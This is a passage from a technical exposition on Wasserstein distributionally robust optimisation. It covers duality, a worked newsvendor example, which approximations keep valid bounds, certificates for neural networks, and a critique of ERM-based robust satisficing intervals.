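The dual has one multiplier $\lambda$ for the transport budget and one inner maximisation per data point. Minimising over $x$ and $\lambda$ together gives the certificate. If the loss is convex in $x$, this joint minimisation is convex too.

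*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof of the equality by treating the worst expected loss as a function $v(\rho)$ of the radius. If one distribution lies within $\rho_1$ of the centre and another within $\rho_2$, their equal mixture lies within $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$ of the centre, and its expected loss is the average of theirs. The function $v$ is therefore concave, so it is the lower envelope of the straight lines above it. The lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that stays above the curve meets the vertical axis at $g(\lambda)=\sup_r\{v(r)-\lambda r\}$, which gives $v(\rho)=\min_\lambda\{\lambda\rho+g(\lambda)\}$. Computing $g(\lambda)$ involves no limit on the radius, so it splits into a separate maximisation for each data point.

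Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved the equality for losses made of concave pieces. Zhang and colleagues prove it without assuming convexity. They require only an interchangeability principle, which lets one choose the best location for each data point separately and then average. This principle always holds for a finite sample, so the dual is exact even for a neural network's loss, though the inner maxima may be hard to compute.

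Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) point out in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* that the result is ordinary linear programming duality if the data can take only finitely many values. When demand is a whole number from 0 to 100, the maximisation has $101^2=10{,}201$ variables, one for the mass moved between each ordered pair of values, and the dual has 102 variables.

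### The dual by hand

In an example with demands 12, 35, 48, 71 and 90, the order is 80, the radius is 5 and demand is capped at 100. The loss is convex in demand, so the penalised loss $\ell(80,\xi)-\lambda|\xi-\xi_i|$ is largest at the observation itself, at 0 or at 100. With $\lambda=2$, moving the observation 71 to 100 raises its contribution from 9 to $80-2\cdot29=22$, and moving 90 to 100 raises its contribution from 40 to $80-2\cdot10=60$. The other three stay where they are and contribute 68, 45 and 32. The five maxima average 45.4, and adding $\lambda\rho=10$ gives 55.4.

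The best multiplier is $71/29$, or about 2.45, and gives a worst-case expected loss of 54.1. With this multiplier, the observation 71 contributes 9 whether it stays or moves to 100. The worst distribution moves all the mass at 90 to 100, which uses 2 units of the budget, and uses the remaining 3 units to move about 52% of the mass at 71 to 100. The first move raises the expected loss from 38.8 by 8, and the second raises it by a further 7.3. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives the general form of this construction, which mixes two transport maps, one that moves too little mass and one that moves too much, in the proportion that uses the budget exactly.

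### Exact convex and linear programs

If the loss is concave in the data, each inner problem is a concave maximisation, so any local maximum is global. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn extend this to a loss that is the maximum of $K$ concave functions, which requires $K$ concave maximisations per observation. They replace each maximisation with its dual, a minimisation, which turns the whole problem into one finite convex program.

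For affine pieces, $\ell=\max_k(a_k^\top\xi+b_k)$, and data confined to a polytope $C\xi\le d$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\lambda,s,\gamma}\quad & \lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N s_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & b_k+a_k^\top\xi_i+\gamma_{ik}^\top(d-C\xi_i)\le s_i,\\
& \lVert C^\top\gamma_{ik}-a_k\rVert_*\le\lambda,\qquad \gamma_{ik}\ge0\qquad\text{for all } i,k.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s_i$ is the inner maximum for observation $i$, the vectors $\gamma_{ik}$ are dual variables for the constraints that define the polytope, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm, the largest inner product with a vector of norm 1. The program is linear if the transport distance is the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm. Its size does not depend on the radius.

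The newsvendor's loss has the pieces $x-\xi$ and $4\xi-4x$. For the shortage piece, if the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 4, the dual variable for the cap on demand must be at least $4-\lambda$, and the first constraint becomes $s_i\ge4(100-x)-\lambda(100-\xi_i)$. The right-hand side is the loss at a demand of 100 minus $\lambda$ times the distance from $\xi_i$ to 100, as in the calculation by hand. The order $x$ enters linearly, so it can be another variable in the linear program. With 100 observations, the program then has 502 variables.

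The method extends to several related problems:

- *Several products.* If a shop stocks ten titles with two pieces each, the total loss is a maximum over $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations. When transport distance adds up over titles, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn handle each title separately. With 100 days of data, this needs about 2,000 constraints of the first kind instead of 102,400.
- *Probabilities.* The loss can be 1 outside a safe polytope and 0 inside, which yields the worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome. If demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the probability that it reaches 80 is 20%. Over a ball of radius 5 it can be as high as 51.6%, when all the mass between 48.4 and 80 moves to 80.
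- *Concave losses.* A minimum of affine pieces also leads to a linear program.

For probabilities and for minima of affine pieces, the program is linear only when the decision is fixed. If the safe set or the pieces depend on the decision, the joint problem is no longer convex.

### The closed form and the ERM order

Suppose the loss is convex in the data and the data can take any value in $\mathbb{R}^m$. If $\lambda\ge L$, moving an observation never raises its penalised loss, because the loss gains at most $L$ per unit of distance. The inner maximum is then $\ell(x,\xi_i)$. If $\lambda<L$, the loss rises faster than $\lambda$ somewhere, and by convexity it keeps rising at least that fast in the same direction, so the inner maximum is infinite. The best multiplier is therefore $L$, and

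$$\hat J_\rho(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(x,\xi_i)+L\rho .$$

If the data have a restricted range, the right-hand side is still an upper bound.

The newsvendor's loss has $L=4$ for every order. If demand can be any real number, the worst case adds the same $4\rho$ to the average loss of every order. The best order is therefore the ERM order at every radius, and the certificate is the empirical minimum plus $4\rho$. With the five demands and a radius of 5, the order is 71 and the certificate is $38.8+20=58.8$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this agreement between the robust and ERM orders could explain why ERM performs surprisingly well on new data in such problems.

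The decision does change when $L$ depends on it. Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ from inputs $z$ with coefficients $\beta$, its loss is the absolute error, and only the inputs can move. Then $L=\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, and the robust problem adds the penalty $\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, a standard form of regularisation.

There may be no distribution in the ball that attains the worst-case expected loss. An order of 95, for example, is above all five demands and has an average loss of 43.8. If demand can be any real number, its worst-case expected loss is 63.8. Distributions in the ball come arbitrarily close to this value by moving less and less mass further and further above 95. None reaches it, because the mass must first travel up to 95, and the loss falls along the way. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that a worst-case distribution exists if the set $\Xi$ is bounded or the loss is concave.

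### Worst distributions with and without a cap on demand

The dual also holds when the ball is centred on the source distribution. Suppose demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the radius is 5 and the order is 80. The expected loss of this order under the source distribution is 40.

Without a cap, the worst expected loss is the 60 found earlier, and the multiplier is 4. More than one distribution attains this loss. Raising only the demands above 90 by 50 each gives the same Wasserstein distance and the same expected loss as raising every demand above 80 by 25.

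With demand capped at 100, the worst distribution is unique. Moving a demand above 80 up to 100 still adds 4 to the loss per unit of distance. A demand $\xi$ below 80 has a loss of $80-\xi$, and moving it to 100 raises the loss to 80. The gain is $\xi$ over a distance of $100-\xi$, a ratio of 4 at 80 and of 1 at 50. Moving a demand down to 0 gains only 1 per unit. The budget therefore goes to the highest demands first, down to a threshold $a$ at which it runs out:

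$$\int_a^{100}\frac{100-\xi}{100}\,d\xi=\frac{(100-a)^2}{200}=5,\qquad a\approx68.4 .$$

Under the worst distribution, demand is exactly 100 on 31.6% of days and otherwise uniform between 0 and 68.4. The demands above 80 contribute 8 to the rise and those between 68.4 and 80 contribute 8.6, for a total of 16.6. The multiplier is the ratio at the threshold, $68.4/31.6\approx2.16$.

An order of 80 is no longer the best choice for such a ball, because demand is at its maximum on more than a fifth of days and each extra copy saves 4 whenever it sells. The best order is 92. The worst distribution for that order moves every demand above 80 to 100 and uses the remaining 3 units of the budget to lower smaller demands.

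| Ball of radius 5 around uniform demand | No cap | Cap at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected loss of ordering 80 | 60 | 56.6 |
| Multiplier for that order | 4 | 2.16 |
| Order with the smallest worst expected loss | 80 | 92 |
| Optimal worst-case loss | 60 | 51.0 |

With the five observed demands as the centre, the cap lowers the certificate from 58.8 to 49.8, and every order from 88.4 to 96 gives this lower value. A known limit on the data can tighten the certificate considerably, but the decision then depends on the radius.

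### Hard cases

In a two-stage problem, the decision-maker acts again after seeing the data. For example, a shop might order newspapers in the evening and buy extra copies from its neighbours in the morning. The loss then includes the optimal value of a second linear program, and the difficulty of the minimax problem depends on where the uncertain data enter that program. If they enter the prices, the loss is a minimum of affine functions of the data, so it is concave, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain a program of moderate size. If they enter the constraints, such as the demand the shop must meet, the loss is a maximum of affine functions, one for each vertex of the second program's dual feasible set. The number of vertices can grow exponentially, so the exact linear program generally has exponential size. A 20-dimensional cube, for instance, has 40 facets but more than a million vertices.

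One response is to use a Wasserstein ball of type infinity, in which no mass may move further than $\rho$, so the observations do not share a transport budget. *Tractable Reformulations of Distributionally Robust Two-stage Stochastic Programs with ∞-Wasserstein Distance* (2019) gives conditions under which the worst case is tractable even if both the prices and the constraints are uncertain, and a complexity analysis of how far these conditions can be relaxed. This ball is smaller than a type 1 ball of the same radius, so its radius needs a separate justification.

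The problem can be hard even when the loss is convex in the data, because a convex function on a box is largest at a corner, and a 20-dimensional box has over a million corners to compare. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, argue that tractable convex forms for Wasserstein balls exist only under stringent conditions on how the loss depends on the data. For balls built from divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, efficient methods need only convexity in the decision. The distributions in those balls only reweight the observed points, so there is no search for new locations, but the balls cannot contain a continuous source distribution.

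Some losses outside the standard list are still manageable, such as the squared loss in linear regression. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that for every type $p$ from 2 to infinity, each absolute prediction error grows by $t_i\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ in the worst case, where the $t_i$ share a common budget. The paper reduces the search for the worst case to maximising a function of one variable with a single peak, which can be done efficiently. For type 2, the worst-case loss is $(\mathrm{RMSE} + \rho\lVert\beta\rVert_*)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error.

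### Which approximations keep the bound

The dual is a minimum over $x$ and $\lambda$, so a solver does not have to finish. Whenever the ball contains the source distribution, every decision $x$ and every multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ satisfy

$$J(x)\le\hat J_\rho(x)\le\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl[\ell(x,\xi)-\lambda\lVert\xi-\xi_i\rVert\bigr].$$

If the solver stops early or returns a poor decision, the bound may be loose, but it remains valid for the chosen decision.

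This does not extend to the inner maximum, which must be computed exactly or overestimated. Suppose the order is 80, the radius is 5 and demand is capped at 100, and a solver runs gradient ascent from each of the five observed demands. At $\lambda=2$, the observation 71 is at a local peak of height 9, so the search that starts there never moves. The global peak, of height 22, is at a demand of 100, beyond a valley at 80. The table compares the resulting totals with the exact ones.

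| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Exact inner maxima | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 52.8 |
| 2.45 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |

The worst expected loss of this order is 54.1. Two entries in the local column fall below that value, while none in the exact column do. Minimising over the multiplier makes the error worse, because it tends to select the values at which the local search fails. As $\lambda$ approaches 1 from above, the reported figure falls to 49.8. This might still exceed the expected loss under the source, but the proof of the guarantee no longer applies.

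Several substitutes for the exact inner maximum are safe because they never underestimate it. One can drop the limits on the data, or use the convex program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn even if the loss is not made of concave pieces. If the loss has a known Lipschitz constant $L$, one can also use the average loss plus $L\rho$.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a bound that needs neither convexity nor a Lipschitz constant. Let $C(t)$ be the smallest concave function that is at least the largest rise in loss from moving any one observation by a distance of at most $t$. Under any transport plan, the average rise is at most the average of $C$ over the distances moved. By Jensen's inequality this is at most $C$ of the average distance, and hence at most $C(\rho)$.

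For the order of 80 in the example, $C(5)=20$, so the bound is 58.8, the same as the Lipschitz bound. Moving the observation 90 can raise the loss by 4 per unit for ten units, and $C$ applies that gain to all five observations. Chu also gives a lower bound, which allots a budget of $\rho$ to each observation and moves part of its mass to raise the loss as much as possible. The lower bound here is 48.2, and the exact value is 54.1.

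Other common approximations can fall below the worst case:

- *First-order formulas* multiply the radius by the size of the loss gradient at the data. As Chu notes, they hold only in the limit of small radii and are not upper bounds. For an order of 95 on the unrestricted line, the gradient at every observed demand has size 1, so the formula gives 48.8 where the worst case is 63.8.
- *Smoothing* replaces the maximum with $\mu\log$ of the average of $e^{(\cdot)/\mu}$ over $\Xi$. An average never exceeds a maximum, so the result is never too high. With $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=2$, it turns the inner maximum of 22 for the observation 71 into about 16.7.
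- *A grid* of candidate data values omits all the values between its points.
- *A specific bad distribution* from the ball gives a lower bound on the worst case. It is useful as a stress test and for checking how loose an upper bound is.

### Neural networks

When the decision is the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network, the loss is generally neither convex in $\theta$ nor a maximum of a few concave functions of the data. The inequality above holds for any $\theta$, so the outer problem affects only how good the network is, while the validity of the certificate depends on the inner maximum.

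Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed a way around this difficulty in 2017. They used a squared transport cost, which corresponds to a ball of type 2, and fixed the multiplier in advance. Training then minimises the average over the data of

$$\sup_{z}\bigl[\ell(\theta,z)-\lambda\lVert z-\xi_i\rVert^2\bigr].$$

If the second derivative of the loss in every direction of $z$ is at most $H$, the bracket has second derivative at most $H-2\lambda$. For $\lambda>H/2$ it is strictly concave, so gradient ascent finds the global maximum. Adding $\lambda\rho^2$ then gives a valid upper bound on the worst case over a type 2 ball of any radius $\rho$.

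The argument requires a smooth loss and a proven value of $H$. A network with kinks, such as one with rectified linear units, has no finite $H$, and neither does the newsvendor loss. A large $\lambda$ also makes $\lambda\rho^2$ large, so the bound is most useful for small radii.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, also note that an inner loop of this kind is reliable only when the penalty is strong and the perturbations are small. Their algorithm updates the network and a transport map together in a single loop and works for any penalty. It takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps to reach a point where the gradients are within $\varepsilon$ of zero. With a weak penalty, such a point may be only a local saddle, so the value there may not be an upper bound. The map is more useful for stress testing, where Cheng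 and colleagues train a second network to reproduce it and generate bad cases from inputs outside the training sample.

*A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex minEmax problems* (Liu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem in the outer step, where an inner search that comes close to the maximum can still return a misleading gradient for the decision. With an order of 80.1, a cap of 100 and $\lambda=0$, the worst demand is 0, with a loss of 80.1, while a demand of 100 gives a loss of 79.6. Raising the order by one unit adds 1 to the loss at a demand of 0 but subtracts 4 at a demand of 100, so if the search returns 100, the gradient step raises the order when it should lower it.

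Their method smooths the inner maximum with the exponential average described above and gradually reduces $\mu$. They prove that its limit points are stationary, so no small step from them improves the objective to first order, but they may not be globally optimal. They also show that for a type 1 ball the multiplier never needs to exceed $L$, which keeps the search within a bounded interval. In experiments on newsvendor, regression and adversarial learning problems, the method was competitive with existing ones. Because the smoothed values are too low, certifying the final decision would still require bounding its exact inner maxima.

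After training, one fixes $\theta$ and looks for a provable overestimate. The simplest is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which quickly becomes loose. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, whatever the network does. Chu replaces each constant with a concave function $F(t)$ that bounds how far a layer's output can move when its input moves by $t$. To combine two layers, one applies the second layer's function to the first's. For a layer of logistic sigmoid units, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the function is $F(t)=\sigma(t/2)-\sigma(-t/2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. An input change of 8 can then move the output by at most about 0.96. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant of $1/4$ gives a bound of 2, although the unit's output only ranges from 0 to 1. Chu derives similar functions for normalisation and attention layers.

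The dimension problem from the previous section also arises when inputs have thousands of coordinates, because a ball that provably contains the source distribution is then too large to be useful. A certificate for a smaller ball still bounds the worst expected loss over that ball, but the 95% guarantee for new data can no longer be based on the ball containing the source distribution.

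## Building a two-sided interval from empirical risk minimisation

The robust certificate gives an upper bound on the expected loss. To judge whether a different order could save much, a newsvendor also needs a lower bound on the expected cost of any order. If every order costs at least 35 a day on average and the present one costs at most 44, a better order can save at most 9 a day on average. Li and colleagues (2024) obtain both bounds from ERM by taking the empirical minimum plus or minus $L$ times the radius.

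### The interval and its proof

Let $\rho$ be a radius for which the ball around the sample contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$, as in the guarantee for the certificate. Suppose that $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss for every allowed decision. Then the ERM decision $\hat x$ satisfies

$$P^N\bigl\{\hat J^*-L\rho\;\le\;J^*\;\le\;J(\hat x)\;\le\;\hat J^*+L\rho\bigr\}\ge1-\beta .$$

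To prove this, suppose that the ball does contain $P$. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein bound then gives $|J(x)-\hat J(x)|\le L\rho$ for all decisions at once.

- *Upper end.* Applied to the ERM decision, the bound gives $J(\hat x)\le\hat J(\hat x)+L\rho=\hat J^*+L\rho$.
- *Lower end.* Let $x^*$ be the best decision under $P$. The bound gives $J^*=J(x^*)\ge\hat J(x^*)-L\rho$. No decision has a sample average below the empirical minimum, so $\hat J(x^*)\ge\hat J^*$ and therefore $J^*\ge\hat J^*-L\rho$.

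The middle inequality holds by the definition of $J^*$. With 95% confidence, the interval therefore contains both the optimal loss and the expected loss of the ERM decision, and the regret is then at most its width, $2L\rho$.

For the newsvendor with 100 observations, the radius is 13.6 and $L=4$, so the margin is 54.3. The table gives the average endpoints of the 95% interval. The true optimal loss is 40.

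| Observations | Margin | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.3 | −14.7 | 93.9 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 57.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 34.6 | 45.4 |
| 18,444 | 4.0 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

With 100 observations, the interval is uninformative for the newsvendor because it contains the whole range from 0 to 80 that is known without data. The average lower end rises above zero only at about 190 observations. A margin of 1 would take about 295,000 observations, or about 800 years of daily sales.

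The margin is much larger than the typical error of the estimate at the centre of the interval. At an order of 80, the daily loss has a standard deviation of 23.1, so its average over 100 days has a standard deviation of 2.3, less than a twentieth of the margin. The regret limit is even looser, at 108.6, while the ERM order's average regret at this sample size is 0.4.

### The robust satisficing model

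The interval comes from work on a different robust method. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision-maker for a target loss $\tau$ instead of a radius. Their argument is that a manager can judge an acceptable cost more easily than a distance between distributions. The model then looks for the decision whose expected loss rises above the target as slowly as possible when the distribution moves away from the sample:

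$$k_\tau=\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\;k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]\le\tau+k\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\ \text{ for every distribution } Q.$$

Long and colleagues call $k_\tau$ the fragility. With a fragility of 2, for example, the expected loss under a distribution at distance 3 from the sample is at most 6 above the target. The constraint covers every distribution, however distant, whereas Wasserstein DRO covers only those inside its ball.

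Setting $Q=\hat P_N$ in the constraint gives $\hat J(x)\le\tau$, so the target can't be below the empirical minimum. As Long and colleagues suggest, Li and colleagues set $\tau=(1+\varepsilon)\hat J^*$, where the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the relative increase in sample loss that the decision-maker accepts in exchange for lower fragility. When $\varepsilon=0$, only ERM decisions meet the constraint.

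This form of the tolerance assumes a positive empirical minimum. If a portfolio's smallest average loss is −5, meaning a gain of 5, a 10% tolerance sets the target at −5.5, which no portfolio reaches on the sample. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 follow-up by adding the tolerance to the empirical minimum instead of multiplying by it.

The model has an upper bound built in. If the ball of radius $\rho$ contains $P$, putting $Q=P$ in the constraint gives

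$$J(x)\le\tau+k\rho$$

for every pair $(x,k)$ that satisfies it. Long and colleagues already proved this, so what the 2024 paper adds is mainly the lower end. Its main theorem covers the satisficing decision $\hat x_\tau$ at any tolerance:

$$\hat J^*-L\rho\;\le\;J^*\;\le\;J(\hat x_\tau)\;\le\;\tau+k_\tau\rho .$$

Li and colleagues write the lower end as $\tau/(1+\varepsilon)-L\rho$, but $\tau/(1+\varepsilon)$ is just the empirical minimum, so the tolerance has no effect on it.

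They also show that the fragility never exceeds $L$. The ERM decision's expected loss under any $Q$ is at most $\hat J^*+L\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\tau+L\,W(Q,\hat P_N)$, so it satisfies the constraint with $k=L$. Replacing $k_\tau$ with $L$ gives a simpler upper end, $\tau+L\rho$, which doesn't require calculating the fragility. At zero tolerance, this gives the interval at the start of the section.

### What the tolerance does

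Suppose the observed demands are 12, 35, 48, 71 and 90, with demand capped at 100. The source distribution is at a distance of about 5.3 from this sample, so a ball of radius 6 contains it. The newsvendor couldn't know this, and a 95% radius for five observations would be 60.7. The example uses 6 because a small radius makes the effect of the tolerance visible.

An order of 90 is one of the orders that tie for the empirical minimum of 38.8. To find its fragility, one compares the loss at each observation with the loss at other demands, less $k$ per unit of distance. For $k$ between 1 and 4, only the observation 90 gains from moving. Its loss rises from 0 to 40 at a demand of 100, which is 10 units away, so the net gain is $40-10k$. The target leaves room for the five losses to rise by $5(\tau-38.8)$ in total. Equating the two gives

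$$k_\tau=4-\frac{\tau-38.8}{2}.$$

Below $k=1$, moving demands down to 0 is also worthwhile, and the fragility falls much more slowly. No other order has a lower fragility at any of the targets in the table.

| Tolerance | Target $\tau$ | Fragility | Upper end $\tau+k_\tau\rho$ | Simpler end $\tau+L\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 40.7 | 3.03 | 58.9 | 64.7 |
| 10% | 42.7 | 2.06 | 55.0 | 66.7 |
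| 15.5% | 44.8 | 1 | 50.8 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 46.6 | 0.95 | 52.3 | 70.6 |

The fourth column falls and then rises, so some tolerance above zero gives the best bound. In the last column, every increase in tolerance makes the bound worse. Li and colleagues criticise the 2024 results for this in their follow-up, because a larger target only loosens the bound and brings no provable gain in robustness. The regret bound of the 2024 paper, $\varepsilon J^*+(2+\varepsilon)L\rho$, has the same defect.

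The best value in the fourth column, 50.8, is also the robust certificate at radius 6, and this is no accident. Let $G(x,k)$ be the average over the observations of the inner maxima, $\sup_\xi[\ell(x,\xi)-k\lVert\xi-\xi_i\rVert]$. The satisficing model finds the smallest $k$ for which some decision has $G(x,k)\le\tau$. The robust problem, in its dual form, minimises $k\rho+G(x,k)$. Any satisficing solution therefore has $\tau+k_\tau\rho\ge k_\tau\rho+G(\hat x_\tau,k_\tau)\ge\hat J^*_\rho$, and the two sides are equal if the target is the value of $G$ at the robust optimum. Hence

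$$\hat J^*_\rho=\min_\tau\,\{\tau+k_\tau\rho\}.$$

Whatever tolerance the decision-maker picks, the certificate at the same radius is at least as low as the satisficing bound.

Because they share the function $G$, the fragility is also as hard to compute as the certificate. Long and colleagues call the two reformulations remarkably similar. According to *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), which extends the model to other types of Wasserstein distance, the two problems are computationally equivalent. Only the simpler endpoint, which uses $L$ in place of the fragility, avoids the inner maxima, but it loses the benefit of the tolerance.

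The two methods can still lead to different decisions, because the user sets a target in one and a radius in the other. Long and colleagues give an example with several stores, where an ordinary unit costs 1 and an emergency unit costs 2. Suppose there are ten stores, each with demand between 0 and 100, and the reference demand is 0 everywhere. A robust model that guards against every demand pattern with a total of at most 400 units orders nothing, because one more unit in every store costs 10, while the worst pattern can put all its demand in four stores, where the extra units save only 8. With a target cost of 100, the satisficing model orders 10 units for each store.

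The satisficing model and DRO are closer for Wasserstein balls than in that comparison, which uses a set of demand patterns. For regression with a convex Lipschitz loss, Li and colleagues solve the satisficing model at a given tolerance and obtain a multiplier. Wasserstein DRO with this multiplier as its radius gives the same coefficients. In the follow-up, they credit Wang and co-authors with a similar correspondence for convex problems in general.

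The 2024 experiments compare how easy the two methods are to tune. With two coefficients and a changed target distribution, the methods' best results were comparable. When the setting was up to 15% away from its best value, the mean squared error of Wasserstein DRO rose to as much as 0.30, while that of satisficing stayed around 0.125. This is evidence that satisficing is less sensitive to its target than Wasserstein DRO is to its own setting, but the experiments measured prediction error, not the coverage or width of the interval.

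One large-sample claim in the 2024 paper is stronger than its proof supports. Li and colleagues drop the margins and conclude that, from some sample size on, the satisficing decision's expected loss lies between $\tau/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\tau$. At zero tolerance the two ends coincide, so the expected loss of the ERM order would have to equal the empirical minimum exactly. With continuous demand this has probability zero at every sample size. The proof does show that, as the margins shrink to zero, any limit of the expected loss lies between $J^*$ and $(1+\varepsilon)J^*$.

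### Comparison with Wasserstein DRO

Li and colleagues claim that their interval has two advantages over the certificate of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. They say that it bounds the optimal loss from below as well as above, and that it requires only ERM instead of solving a minimax problem.

Both guarantees rely on the same event, $W(P,\hat P_N)\le\rho$. They use the same radius, so they have the same slow rate in high dimensions. When this event occurs, all bounds that hold for every distribution in the ball hold for $P$ simultaneously, including lower bounds. Reporting a lower bound alongside the certificate therefore does not reduce the confidence level.

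The natural lower end is the best-case value, which replaces the worst distribution in the ball with the most favourable one:

$$\check J^*_\rho=\min_x\ \inf_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

On the containment event, all the bounds line up:

$$\hat J^*-L\rho\;\le\;\check J^*_\rho\;\le\;J^*\;\le\;J(\hat x_\rho)\;\le\;\hat J^*_\rho\;\le\;\hat J^*+L\rho .$$

The certificate's guarantee already gives $J^* \le \hat J^*_\rho$, and the best-case value is at most $J^*$ because the ball contains $P$. The two outer inequalities follow from the Lipschitz constant.

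- *Left end.* Every distribution $Q$ in the ball is within $\rho$ of the sample, so $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]\ge\hat J(x)-L\rho\ge\hat J^*-L\rho$ for every decision.
- *Right end.* The worst expected loss of any decision is at most $\hat J(x)+L\rho$. Minimising both sides over $x$ gives the last inequality.

The outermost inequalities hold for every sample, whether or not the ball contains $P$. So at the same radius, the certificate is never above the ERM interval's upper end, and the best-case value is never below the interval's lower end.

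The consistency proof of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn already contained the middle of the chain, including the robust decision's own loss, which the comparison in the 2024 paper leaves out. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also optimise over the ball in the favourable direction, though for probabilities rather than expected losses. They compute the largest probability of a safe outcome and the largest probability of an unsafe one, which together bound the risk from both sides. In a ball of radius 5 around uniform demand, the probability that demand reaches 80 can be as high as 51.6%, as shown in the previous section. It can also be zero, because moving the top fifth of the mass below 80 takes only 2 units of transport.

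### The chain in numbers

With the five demands, a radius of 6 and demand capped at 100, an order of 90 is among the robust orders, and the six quantities are:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Empirical minimum minus $L\rho$ | 14.8 |
| Best-case value | 20.3 |
| Optimal loss | 40 |
| Expected loss of the robust order | 42.5 |
| Robust certificate | 50.8 |
| Empirical minimum plus $L\rho$ | 62.8 |

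The interval from the ball is 30.5 wide, compared with 48 for the ERM interval.

To find the best-case value, we only need to consider moving each observation to a single point. If a distribution spreads the mass of one observation over several demands, replacing them with their average never increases the distance moved or, because the loss is convex in demand, the expected loss. The problem is then to choose the order and the new demands together to minimise the average loss, with a total movement of at most $5\cdot6=30$. The solution orders 65.5 and moves the demands of 90 and 71 down to 65.5, which uses $24.5+5.5=30$. The other three demands leave 53.5, 30.5 and 17.5 units unsold, an average of 20.3 over the five days.

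For the newsvendor, the joint minimisation is a linear program with no maximum, because the order and the distribution are both chosen to minimise the loss. In general, the problem is convex whenever the loss is jointly convex in the decision and the data. A portfolio's return multiplies the weights by the uncertain returns, so it isn't jointly convex, and the joint minimisation can have several local minima. In such cases, $\hat J^*-L\rho$ is a valid lower bound that is easier to compute but looser.

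The difference is larger at a radius of 13.6, which 95% confidence requires with 100 observations. Suppose the demands are spread so evenly that their empirical distribution is practically uniform. The table gives both intervals for the optimal loss.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical minimum plus or minus $L\rho$ | −14.3 | 94.3 |
| Best-case value and robust certificate, demand capped at 100 | 11.4 | 59.6 |

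Both ends of the interval from the ball improve on the limits of 0 and 80 that hold without data, which is not true of the ERM interval. The cap doesn't add an assumption, because the formula for the radius already requires demand to stay between 0 and 100. The ERM interval uses this range to set the radius but not to convert the radius into a loss.

The certificate of 59.6 bounds the expected loss of the robust order of 92 and also the optimal loss, but not the loss of the ERM order of 80. A newsvendor who prefers to order 80 should report that order's worst expected loss over the ball, which is 68.6 and still well below 94.3. The robust order has the better guarantee, but its expected loss under the source is 43.6, compared with 40 for the ERM order.

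Wasserstein DRO doesn't always require solving a minimax problem either. If demand can take any value, the certificate equals $\hat J^*+L\rho$ exactly, a formula that Kuhn and colleagues state for a type 1 ball around any centre. Solving the ERM problem is then enough for both methods, and they give the same upper bound. If demand is capped, the robust problem for 100 observations is the linear program with 502 variables from the previous section.

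Fixing the multiplier at $\lambda=L$ in the dual of the robust problem gives the bound $\hat J(x)+L\rho$, which is the upper end of the ERM interval. Solving the robust problem means searching for a multiplier that gives a smaller bound.

Li and colleagues also argue that satisficing avoids the continuity assumptions that DRO needs for strong duality, the exact equality between the robust problem's value and its dual's. But an upper bound requires only that the dual's value be at least as large as the robust problem's, which holds without those assumptions.

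Convenience is all that remains of the claimed advantage. The decision-maker has often solved the ERM problem anyway, and adding a margin takes one multiplication. For a large model, where each inner maximum is hard to compute, this convenience can matter more than a narrower interval. But the multiplication requires a value of $L$, and the lower end requires the true empirical minimum.

### The price of a Lipschitz constant

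The upper end of the interval involves only the ERM decision, so that decision's Lipschitz constant, $L(\hat x)$, is enough. For the lower end, $L$ must hold for every decision that might be best, because this end involves the unknown best decision $x^*$.

For the newsvendor, the constant $L$ is 4 for every order quantity. In linear regression with the absolute error as the loss, it depends on the vector of coefficients $x$, and equals $\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+1}$ if inputs and labels can both move and distance is Euclidean. If the coefficients can be any real numbers, no finite $L$ exists, and the interval has no lower end. Li and colleagues list the absolute error among the losses that satisfy their assumption, but this is true only if the coefficients are restricted to a bounded set, a restriction they make in an appendix when discussing a related condition.

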